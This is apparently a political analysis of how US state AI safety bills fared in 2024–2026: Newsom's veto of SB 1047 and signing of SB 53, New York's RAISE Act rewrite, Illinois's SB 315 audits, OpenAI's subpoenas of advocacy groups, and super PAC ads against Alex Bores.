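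The evidence about Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor, is better. White and Korte list him among the bill's influential opponents and note that he had previously supported both Newsom and Wiener. The Los Angeles Times includes him among more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to help Newsom fight the 2021 recall attempt. Astral Codex Ten puts Conway's gift at $200,000 and says he helped organise the industry against the recall. The blog's account comes from anonymous supporters of the bill, yet it says only that Conway "apparently" lobbied against it. Transformer, also without naming a source, says he seemed to threaten Wiener's career.

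Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state government in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times, but that sum covered SB 1047 and dozens of other policies.

Newsom may not have needed much persuading to veto the bill. He had been friendly with technology executives since his years as mayor of San Francisco, and the state budget depends heavily on tech workers' income taxes. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in the city's politics, told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organised local opposition, especially from the industry that causes the largest swings in that revenue. His spokesman, Bob Salladay, said the governor rejected a "friend-or-enemy framing" of the technology industry. Newsom's record that year partly supports this, since he signed a bill to limit addictive social media feeds for children despite opposition from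 two of the industry's trade associations.

Even if lobbying caused the veto, we would still need to know what the lobbyists said, which could have been about open source, jobs or the donors behind the Center for AI Safety. One surviving piece of evidence is a letter that Meta sent to Newsom's staff and leading legislators in June. Korte and Gardiner (2024), in *Big Tech and the little guy*, report that Meta criticized the proposal in detail and said it "fundamentally misunderstands" AI. These are objections to the bill's content, though a company would probably be more careful in a letter than in a private meeting.

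### Pressure from Congress

Senior Democrats made a veto politically safer for Newsom by opposing the bill. Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote to him and to the Speaker of the State Assembly, and contacted other lawmakers before a key vote, according to White and Korte. Nancy Pelosi, who is close to Newsom, also opposed the bill, and praised him on X less than an hour after he vetoed it.

Lofgren's reasons overlap with Newsom's. In a statement that KQED quotes, she said that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data" and be "fit for purpose", which closely resembles the language of his veto message. She may well have written the statement after the veto, since she also said she looked forward to working with the governor "as we move forward", and in that case she could have been echoing him. But she had complained in August that little evidence supported the bill, so Newsom had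 certainly had the chance to hear the argument from her side. He rejected her other main point, that the issue belonged to the federal government.

Pelosi thanked Newsom for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate", but his veto message had called the bill's exemption for small models a flaw. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, found this amusing. If Newsom was following Pelosi's wishes, he did not adopt her reasoning.

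Lovely points out that the bill's opponents relied on one another. OpenAI's letter against the bill cited Pelosi and the other members of Congress, and Pelosi had herself relied on Li. Newsom therefore heard from fewer independent critics than there were letters. Lovely considers several of the repeated claims false, but the claims were about what the bill would do, not about its sponsors.

Pelosi may also have had a personal reason to oppose Wiener. White and Korte report that many people saw her intervention as an attempt to undercut him before a contest with her daughter for her seat in Congress. If that rivalry influenced Newsom, the identity of the bill's author mattered to the veto, though for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. White and Korte attribute the theory only to general opinion, and Newsom's public agreement with Wiener counts slightly against it.

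### Presidential ambitions

Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors would be "a scary thing" for anyone considering a presidential run in the next four to eight years. Transformer's editorial on the veto makes the same argument more confidently. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego who has not declared a side in the dispute, told KQED that Newsom's concern for how people would judge him in five or ten years had guided many of his decisions. As a simpler explanation, Kousser suggested that few people in Sacramento could predict how the bill would affect the industry, so a veto may have looked safer when so many companies were warning of harm.

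Ambition could just as easily have led Newsom to sign the bill. Mowshowitz reports a poll that found 62% of respondents in favour of it and 25% against, with wording that Ball helped to write so that both sides would accept it. A candidate might have wanted to campaign on having stood up to Silicon Valley, with the support of a union of Hollywood actors. Most voters had probably not thought much about the bill, but donors had, so a veto may still have been the better political choice. Since ambition could have explained either decision, the veto is only weak evidence that it motivated him.

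### A private effect of the attacks

Newsom could certainly have known about the attacks on the bill's backers. Pirate Wires published its allegation that Dan Hendrycks had a conflict of interest on 19 July, about a month before Ball's essay, and many of the investors who opposed the bill had easy access to the governor. His distinction between demonstrable and hypothetical risks could also have been a polite way of calling the bill's supporters doomers. But Lofgren made a similar complaint about the evidence without mentioning who paid for the bill.

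No source, named or anonymous, in the accounts of the veto says that anyone raised effective altruism with Newsom, or that he cared about it. The bill's supporters had the most reason to say so, but they blamed other things. Mowshowitz lists three likely causes: worry about innovation, successful lobbying and presidential ambition. Hendrycks, himself a target of the attacks, complained that opponents had spread misinformation about the bill. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations". Supporters may have avoided repeating an unflattering label, but Astral Codex Ten readily calls its own side "doomers" and still attributes the veto to donors and favours.

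Newsom's vetoes of two driverless-truck bills offer the best comparison. In 2023 he vetoed a bill that would have required a human operator in heavy autonomous vehicles, and in 2024 he vetoed a similar one. The 2023 bill was backed by the Teamsters, a powerful labour union that was not seen as part of effective altruism. In his 2024 veto message he argued that California could protect workers and also lead in technology, much as he argued about safety and innovation when he vetoed SB 1047. He was evidently willing to veto a bill that constrained a favoured industry without any attack of this kind on its backers. The attacks may still have influenced his veto of SB 1047, but they aren't needed to explain it.

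### How much weight the message can bear

Newsom's veto message gave only policy reasons and did not mention the bill's sponsors. This is weak evidence that attacks on the sponsors did not influence him, because he would have left out any embarrassing reason, such as a donor's request for a veto or a wish to be president.

Some of the reasons Newsom gave are more credible than others. He expressed concern for evidence both before the veto and in the veto message, and he later appointed experts to study the question. By saying that California should act, he risked displeasing the many people celebrating the veto who wanted no such law, and he acted on that belief the following year. His complaint about smaller models is much less credible, because he is not known to have raised it before the veto and apparently never asked Wiener to fix the problem.

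The veto message is weak evidence of why Newsom vetoed the bill, though it is decent evidence of what he was prepared to do next about AI. His September remarks are probably a better guide to his reasons, since he made them before he had a decision to defend. They suggest that he feared damaging California's leading industry, and that his donors and senior colleagues were telling him this fear was justified.

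## California's SB 53 in 2025

Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, a little over three months after Newsom vetoed the earlier bill. Two of the three groups that had sponsored SB 1047 also sponsored SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September. If distrust of these backers led to the veto of SB 1047, it should also have hurt SB 53, unless other changes outweighed it.

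### A lighter bill

Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the official digest of the final text. A large frontier developer must write, follow and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses national and international standards. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Developers report critical safety incidents to the same office and may not punish employees who disclose a specific and substantial public danger. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that break these rules.

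The digest of SB 53 lists none of SB 1047's heaviest duties, with no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, no yearly outside audit and no customer checks by data centres. SB 53 also narrows liability. A developer that follows its published framework and reports what it must would owe no penalty under the bill merely because somebody else misused its model. Liability for others' misuse had been Li's first objection to SB 1047. SB 53 keeps the plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and overrides new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

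Supporters and neutral analysts described the change in similar terms. A staff analysis for the California Legislature called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* called it a "weaker sequel" in *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

Like the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, SB 53 applies to the developers of the most powerful and expensive models, though its duties are lighter. Newsom had objected that the earlier bill ignored smaller models, so SB 53's similar scope is another reason to doubt that this objection decided the veto.

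### Newsom's expert group

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to study how California should regulate frontier AI. Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. They published their report in June 2025. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, the report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as the first priorities. Wiener amended SB 53 on 8 July, and the legislature amended it three more times before the final votes. According to the staff analysis, the bill is meant to carry out the report's recommendations.

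The report gave the bill's main ideas a source outside Wiener's circle. In 2024 Ball could plausibly write that the Center for AI Safety had all but drafted SB 1047. The same claim about SB 53 would have been harder to defend, because so much of the bill matched the advice of a group that Newsom had chosen and that SB 1047's most respected critic helped to lead. When Newsom signed the bill, the group's three leaders gave it measured approval, saying it "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

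The group complicates this comparison because Newsom may have had more than one reason to appoint it. He may have wanted better evidence, as he said. But he may also have been uneasy about the people behind SB 1047 and wanted his own experts so that he could support a similar policy without seeming to take it from them.

Newsom's office also behaved differently. Wiener had complained that the office did not engage with him over SB 1047. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) quotes him thanking Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". The two accounts differ enough to suggest a real change, even though people are usually generous at signings.

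### The votes and the signing

SB 53 met almost no resistance for most of its time in the legislature. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee passed it 13–0 in April and recommended it for the consent calendar, the list for uncontroversial bills. The full Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May. Nobody voted against it until 29 August, when one member of the Assembly Appropriations Committee did.

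The Assembly passed the final text 59–7 on 12 September, with 14 members not voting, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 29–8 on 13 September. The law firm Fisher Phillips and the legislature's analysis that night both gave the Assembly vote as 45–7, though the analysis noted that the roll call was not yet available. Members probably added their votes later, as they seem to have done with SB 1047.

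In the Assembly, SB 53 won 11 more ayes than SB 1047 and drew nine fewer noes. It also won more than the 54 votes needed to override a veto, which SB 1047 had not reached. The Senate vote hardly changed, going from 30–9 on SB 1047 to 29–8 on SB 53, even though SB 53 was much milder and there was less talk of effective altruism around it. So neither the harsh duties nor the sponsors' reputation can have kept many senators from voting for SB 1047 in 2024, unless new objections to SB 53 cancelled out the gain.

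Party affiliation explains the Senate figures better. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists 37 senators voting aye in May, including Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, the Republicans who had declined to vote on SB 1047 in committee. By September there were eight noes. In both years the Senate passed an early version with almost no opposition and a later one with eight or nine noes. The May vote on SB 53 also came before the expert report, so senators were not voting on the text that became law.

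Josh Becker, the Silicon Valley Democrat who turned against SB 1047 in August 2024, was also among the 37. SB 53 was a milder bill, so his vote doesn't show why he had opposed the earlier one. But if he had come to distrust anything that Wiener and his allies proposed, that distrust had ended within nine months.

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) wrote that the bill would help the state monitor and respond to safety incidents and that it built on the experts' report. He also gave the lack of a comprehensive federal policy as a reason for California to offer a blueprint, which New York later used in part for its own law. If Congress adopted standards at least as strong, he wanted the legislature to align state law with them. He did not mention the sponsoring groups, their funders or their beliefs.

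When Governor Newsom signed SB 53, his press office cited California's share of the world's top AI companies, as he had in his 2024 message vetoing SB 1047. The state's lead in AI evidently did not commit him to signing or vetoing.

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 is better evidence of what he thought of Wiener's allies than his signing message is. If he had found them disreputable, he could have asked another legislator to introduce a bill based on the experts' recommendations.

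### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI put the most aggressive questions to the backers of SB 53 through a lawsuit. Elon Musk had sued to stop OpenAI, which he co-founded, from restructuring as a for-profit company. Encode had filed an amicus brief, a submission from an outsider to the case, supporting some of his arguments. OpenAI then subpoenaed Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, who had spoken for the Center for AI Safety during the dispute over SB 1047.

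Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of OpenAI, published the nine requests in full on his blog (thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*). Most were about Musk, or about Mark Zuckerberg and his company Meta. But the fifth was for every source of Encode's funding, with amounts and dates, and the seventh was for all documents and communications about SB 53.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Early August | OpenAI subpoenas Encode and Calvin |
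| 11 August | OpenAI writes to Newsom about state AI rules |
| 19 August | OpenAI subpoenas the Midas Project and its founder, Tyler Johnston |
| September | The San Francisco Standard reports the subpoenas |
| 12–13 September | Assembly and Senate pass the final text |
| 29 September | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 2 October | OpenAI subpoenas the Future of Life Institute |
| 10 October | Calvin publicises the request about SB 53 |

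The dates come mainly from Goldman (2025), *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*; Krietzberg (2025), *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*; and Field (2025), *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Field counted at least seven non-profits that had received subpoenas.

OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know who funded the groups and whether those funders held stakes in its competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* reports that a company representative, on a call with non-profits that opposed the restructuring, suggested they were "funded by our competitors" and asked them to reveal themselves. In 2024, opponents had described the groups behind Wiener's bill as fronts for effective altruist billionaires,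 and OpenAI now suspected one of those groups of working with Musk.

Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, called the subpoena to Encode a routine step in litigation. He said that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents first and then negotiate a narrower request, and that most of the subpoena's wording showed the company's real interest was Musk. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. But he wrote that the company had "been asking for some time" who was funding Encode's work on both the lawsuit and the bill, which makes it hard to see the seventh request as standard legal wording.

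Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode, had nothing to do with SB 53 and had never spoken to the group. Encode objected to the demand for private communications and handed over no documents. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, accepted that the company could make narrow, well-founded requests for evidence that Musk was harassing it. But he pointed out that Encode's brief had already disclosed funding information, and that three other groups had received subpoenas without filing any brief in the case. One of them, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, reportedly had to answer questions about SB 1047, which had failed a year earlier.

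OpenAI's grounds for suspicion were sometimes very weak. It suspected that the chair of another non-profit had ties to Musk because he lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, which the owners had named after their street. In August a judge who had allowed OpenAI to gather some evidence about Musk's plans said the court was reconsidering because OpenAI was trying to obtain so much.

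The subpoenas are unlikely to have turned many legislators against SB 53, because most people learned only after it became law that OpenAI had demanded Encode's papers on the bill. Legislators could have read about the subpoenas in September, but Mowshowitz writes that the early coverage made the demands sound limited to Musk and Zuckerberg. Calvin told Goldman that he kept quiet about the rest until Newsom had signed the bill because he wanted the public to discuss its merits, not a fight between Encode and OpenAI. The subpoenas therefore can't show how legislators would have responded to a prominent public claim that Musk was behind the bill.

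They did burden the groups. Encode found lawyers who would work for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston, the Midas Project's only employee, sought legal insurance, but every insurer he approached refused him, at least one citing the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* quotes him suggesting that making a group uninsurable is another way to constrain its speech. Johnston's work concerned OpenAI's restructuring, not SB 53, and Encode kept campaigning for the bill until it passed.

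### The companies and the capture charge

OpenAI's August 2024 letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), was headed "OPPOSE". Its approach to SB 53 was less direct. On 11 August 2025, the company's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. According to Goldman, Lehane asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. The next day OpenAI (2025) warned publicly against a "patchwork of state rules" and asked what such rules would have done to the Space Race.

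Calvin argued that this exemption could have freed OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's key requirements. Kwon described it as a comment about harmonisation. Calvin's argument is stronger, because exempting the main companies a bill regulates would remove most of its effect, even if the exemption is described as harmonisation. The final law contains a much smaller provision that lets companies meet its incident-reporting rules by following federal ones. Lehane later claimed credit for helping to improve the bill.

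Andreessen Horowitz remained critical of SB 53. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said the bill would put start-ups at a disadvantage and that states should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of how people build it. His objection was to the bill's content and was similar to the one the firm had made in 2024.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, days before the final votes. This made the charge of regulatory capture somewhat easier to believe, since a company that the bill would regulate openly supported it. But Anthropic had also come to favour SB 1047, so its support for such a bill was not new. The text of SB 53 also counts against the charge, because the duties to publish a framework and report on internal risks fall on large frontier developers, including Anthropic, rather than on the small rivals that a captured law would burden. David Sacks made his accusation against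 Anthropic in October, too late to influence Newsom's decision.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that in August 2026 the company asked the state to add rules to SB 53. Critics who believe that big AI companies want regulation to protect themselves can now cite two such companies. But a year earlier OpenAI had been asking for a way out of the same law, so it doesn't seem to have had a long-standing plan to use the law against competitors.

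### What differed between the two bills

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Shutdown capability, yearly audits, no release of unreasonably risky models | Published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protections |
| Fei-Fei Li | Opposed the bill | Co-led the group whose advice it followed |
| Governor's office, by Wiener's account | Did not engage | Helped to refine the bill |
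| OpenAI | Formally opposed | Sought exemptions, denied opposing |
| Anthropic | Came to favour it after amendments | Endorsed it before the final votes |
| Best-known motive attacks | Public before the final votes | Mostly public after the signing |
| Federal policy | Newsom cited federal guidance in preparation | Newsom cited the lack of a federal framework |
| Super PAC networks | None yet | Leading the Future launched in August |

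The sponsoring groups also changed. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) credits the campaign to Wiener, itself, Encode and the Safe AI Project. The Center for AI Safety, the main target of the attacks on effective altruism in 2024, is not listed. Some of the legislators were also new, because an election had taken place between the two bills.

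The two cases differ in too many ways to isolate any single cause. But Newsom's signing of SB 53 rules out the strongest version of the claim that the attacks worked, which is that he would not sign an AI safety bill from Wiener and his allies. The two cases also suggest that the bill's content and the industry's opposition mattered more than its backers, because content and opposition changed a great deal while Wiener and two of the sponsoring groups stayed the same. The effects of content and opposition are hard to separate, though, because the companies had less to fight once the audits and shutdown rules were gone.

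The attacks could still have affected the bill indirectly. Wiener and the sponsoring groups may have written a milder bill partly because they expected another summer of accusations, and the Center for AI Safety may have stayed in the background because its name would now hurt the bill. But the veto alone would have been reason enough to try a milder bill, and the Center may simply have had other work to do. Wiener and the Center's staff could explain their reasons, and their drafts and emails from the winter after the veto would be better evidence than the roll calls.

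## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act allows a cleaner before-and-after comparison than the California bills. The legislature passed it two months before Leading the Future existed, and Governor Kathy Hochul acted on it after the network had targeted one of the bill's sponsors, Assemblyman Alex Bores. Illinois legislators later voted on a similar bill, SB 315, while the campaign against Bores was still running.

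### The bill New York passed

The text that reached Hochul, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and put "appropriate safeguards" in place. It would also have had to keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them.

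The strictest clause banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents, and the Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

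The bill's ban on release made it closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, although it had no shutdown requirement and no outside audits. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reports that the sponsors dropped whistleblower protections before the final votes, and that Bores said New York's labour law already covered most of the same conduct.

According to Open States, the bill left its Senate committee and passed both houses on 12 June 2025. It had some Republican support from the start. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* lists 17 Senate sponsors, led by the Democrat Andrew Gounardes and including the Republicans George Borrello and Tony Palumbo.

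| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Both houses of New York's legislature pass the RAISE Act |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future starts |
| November 2025 | Leading the Future announces that it will oppose Bores |
| 9 December 2025 | The legislature delivers the bill to Hochul |
| December 2025 | First advertisement against Bores |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the bill, with changes to follow |
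| January 2026 | Second advertisement, about Bores's work for Palantir |
| 22 May 2026 | The Illinois Senate passes SB 315 |
| 23 June 2026 | Bores loses his primary |
| 26 June 2026 | The Illinois legislature sends SB 315 to the governor |
| 6 July 2026 | Governor JB Pritzker signs SB 315 |

New York legislators could not have been afraid of Leading the Future when they voted in June 2025. Some had probably heard the older complaints about effective altruists, but both houses passed the bill anyway. If attacks on the bill's backers did any damage, it was in the six months between the votes and Hochul's signature. *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) dates the announcement about Bores to November, so Hochul had several weeks to notice it before she signed.

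### What Hochul changed

Hochul first offered to replace the whole bill with California's SB 53, almost word for word. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she treated the proposal as her best offer, that the legislators would not accept it, and that the talks seemed for a while to have stalled.

The legislators then won back several points. Hochul had proposed California's rule, which gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident and applies only once they know that one has happened. She agreed to shorten the deadline to 72 hours and to require a report when a company reasonably believes an incident has happened. Developers must also describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, whereas Hochul's version required them to describe only their approach. The legislators secured a new state office to oversee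 frontier developers, with broader authority than California's.

The final RAISE Act dropped the ban on releasing unsafe models and based coverage on a company's revenue instead of its spending on computing. City & State points out that many AI developers raise millions or billions from investors while earning very little, and that the original test would also have covered more companies in China.

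Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it the following year. The chapter amendment, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the entire article the original bill created and replaces it with a new one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal summary of the amended law, notes that the thresholds for computing power and revenue are the same as California's.

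| | Passed in June 2025 | After the chapter amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with yearly revenue over $500 million |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger |
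| Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works | Reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Generally reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Casualties that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The rewrite weakened most of the bill, including the rule on stolen model weights, a change that is easy to overlook. The original bill would have required a developer to report a dangerous theft to the state within three days, but the new law usually doesn't require a report until somebody is hurt.

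A few provisions became stronger. The casualty threshold fell by half, and large developers must now help pay for the new office and file a disclosure statement naming their main owners. They must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

### Hochul's reasons and the industry's requests

Hochul's stated reason, in her signing message, was that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She also wrote on X that the federal government did not care about protecting people from the harms of AI and that she did.

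Her complaint about specificity fits some of the changes. The original bill required developers to adopt appropriate safeguards without defining "appropriate". The new law lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover, from cybersecurity to the use of outside assessors. But lowering the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and replacing the spending test with a revenue test didn't make the law clearer or more specific. A wish for precision also doesn't explain why she first asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours.

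Lobbying explains those changes better. Berman and Oberfield, two New York lawyers, write that technology companies and others "aggressively asserted their views" and that this led Hochul to temper the bill. They say the companies failed to get the longer reporting deadline but narrowed the range of incidents that developers must report. Gounardes told City & State that technology and venture capital firms had been "trying to literally write their own AI safety laws for us". Bores said some in the industry had presented SB 53 as the most that any state should demand.

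Both sponsors had an interest in making their opponents look powerful, but the industry's reaction supports their account. On the day of the signing, Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group, welcomed the decision to align the law "largely" with California's because it would reduce the patchwork of state rules. Associated Press' *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, which had opposed the original bill, accepted the modified one.

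As in California, the effect of the lobbying is hard to separate from that of the objections to the bill's content. A governor would have cut much the same clauses whether she accepted the companies' arguments or merely gave in to them. Hochul may also have had legitimate reasons of her own to copy California. A company that already has to comply with SB 53 can comply with a matching law cheaply, and she could say she was building a common standard while Congress did nothing.

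The attacks on the bill's backers explain much less. Someone who distrusts Bores's donors has no particular reason to prefer a revenue test or a smaller fine. Hochul's stated reasons do not mention his supporters, and one of the clearest attacks on his motives came in January, a month after she signed the bill. In City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12*, Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future accused Bores of writing laws to appease his "ideologically motivated doomer supporters".

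The new text also gives more weight to the doomers' central fear, that a model could evade its developer's control. The original mentioned this only as something to test for, while the amended law lists it as a source of catastrophic risk in its own right, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Much of the wording came from California, so it may not reflect Hochul's personal views, but she would probably have struck it out if she had come to see the bill's backers as cranks.

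Hochul may have had another reason not to want to give Bores a victory. His main rival for the seat in Congress was Micah Lasher, her former director of policy, whom she endorsed. Some people saw a similar motive in Nancy Pelosi's opposition to SB 1047. There is no direct evidence that Hochul had this motive, and signing any version of the RAISE Act gave Bores an achievement to campaign on.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) notes that Hochul signed the bill a week after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Berman and Oberfield read her signature as an act of defiance. She was evidently willing to quarrel with the White House over AI, which makes it less likely that a super PAC's opposition to Bores frightened her.

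### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, closely follows the California and New York laws and adds to them. Two Democrats, Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, sponsored it. Capitol News Illinois reports that developers must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone could soon die or be badly hurt.

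SB 315 adds an annual compliance audit. Any frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to carry it out, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the other two states. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. The penalties match New York's reduced ones.

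SB 1047 had also required yearly outside audits. Less than two years after Newsom vetoed it, Illinois, a large state, adopted them with almost no opposition. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52–5 on 22 May 2026, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*. The House passed it unanimously the same month, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

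At the signing, Pritzker blamed Washington for leaving the states to regulate AI. In remarks published by the Springfield Business Journal, he said many people in Congress were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". He argued that rules could benefit both companies and the public, and that without them a few companies would push the costs of AI onto ordinary people.

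Pritzker publicly cited motives when explaining his decision on an AI safety bill, and the accounts of Newsom's veto and Hochul's negotiations include no comparable statement. But he was accusing the opponents of regulation, not the bill's sponsors, and he used the accusation to justify signing. The opponents' motives may not have been what persuaded him, since he had plenty of other reasons to sign and the accusation suited a Democrat attacking a Republican government.

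### Whether the example of Bores frightened anyone

Leading the Future seems to have wanted other politicians to learn from what happened to Bores. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* notes that he was the only candidate the network had opposed. It compares the network's approach to that of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which sent a message to other candidates by spending more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Bores warned that the spending against him would deter state legislators and members of Congress from regulating AI, according to the Associated Press.

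The Illinois votes are the best available test of that warning. By 22 May, Leading the Future had been advertising against Bores for about five months. A nervous legislator could have voted no, stayed away or asked for the audit to be removed. Hardly any senators voted no, no House member did, and the audit stayed in the bill. But Bores had not yet lost, so the votes show only that the attacks and spending did not frighten Illinois legislators, not how they would have reacted to his defeat.

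Pritzker signed the bill 13 days after the defeat, but his signature is a weaker test than the timing suggests because he already planned to sign, according to the report of the bill's passage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) records that the legislature sent him the bill three days after the primary. By then, a veto would have meant breaking his word and rejecting a bill that both parties had supported. At most, his signature shows that the result in Manhattan did not change his plan.

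New York's legislature also kept passing AI bills. City & State (2026) reports that in the 2026 session both houses passed another bill by Gounardes and Bores, which would make developers disclose information about the data they use to train generative AI. Technology companies had lobbied against it the year before, and it passed while the network was spending millions to keep Bores out of Congress. Senator Pat Fahy, one of the RAISE Act's sponsors, also got a bill passed on the use of generative AI in newsrooms. The two bills show that legislators were still willing to regulate AI, but neither deals with catastrophic risk, so they are weak evidence of whether legislators would take up the cause that had made Bores a target.

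Few legislators have spoken directly about fear. Gounardes said after the signing that he and his colleagues had "fought back" against the industry. In his victory speech, Lasher, an Assembly member, told the two big AI companies interested in the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Bores's campaign even treated the attention as a benefit. All of them had reasons to sound brave. No legislator is known to have said they dropped or softened a bill because of what happened to Bores, but few politicians would admit that.

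Legislators may have kept writing bills but learned from the attacks to stay close to California's text, which the industry had shown it could accept. New York dropped its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and all three states' laws now rely mainly on published plans and incident reports. But California adopted that approach before Leading the Future had named any opponents, and Illinois went beyond it by adding the audit. The best test would be a new bill that revived the ban, because Leading the Future fought a bill with the ban and then accepted one without it.

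In the Bores race, groups partly funded by Anthropic defended him and outspent his attackers. Legislators who watched would have seen that a strict bill can attract wealthy supporters as well as opponents, which may have weakened the threat of attacks on sponsors.

The pressure on state legislators has since become more direct. When the Illinois legislature voted in May 2026, the network's only target was running for Congress in another state. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported in August that committees on both sides of the dispute were spending on state races. Sponsors of AI bills in the 2027 sessions may have seen a colleague in their own legislature targeted.

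## The campaign against Alex Bores in New York's 2026 primary

Alex Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in October 2025, after Representative Jerry Nadler announced he would retire. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and votes so heavily Democratic that the primary effectively chooses its member of Congress. In November, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target because of the RAISE Act. The network's Democratic committee, Think Big, began advertising against him in December and continued into June, the month of the vote.

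In an election, a motive attack is a claim about who funds the candidate or what those funders believe, while a policy attack is about the laws he has written or wants to write. Think Big used both against Bores, along with a line of attack unrelated to AI safety.

### The advertisements in order

The table covers the six items that journalists described in enough detail to classify.

| Date | Item | Type | Effective altruism or "doomer" language reported |
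|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Television and online advertisement on "Albany bureaucrats" | Policy and motive | "Effective altruism", briefly on screen |
| January 2026 | Television and online advertisement on Bores's work for Palantir | Other | None |
| February 2026 | Online spot on donations from Palantir employees | Motive, but not about AI safety | None |
| March 2026 | Mailer on Sam Bankman-Fried's money | Motive | None |
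| May 2026 | Advertisement on why Bores left Palantir | Other | None |
| June 2026 | Television advertisement calling Bores "bought and sold" | Motive | None |

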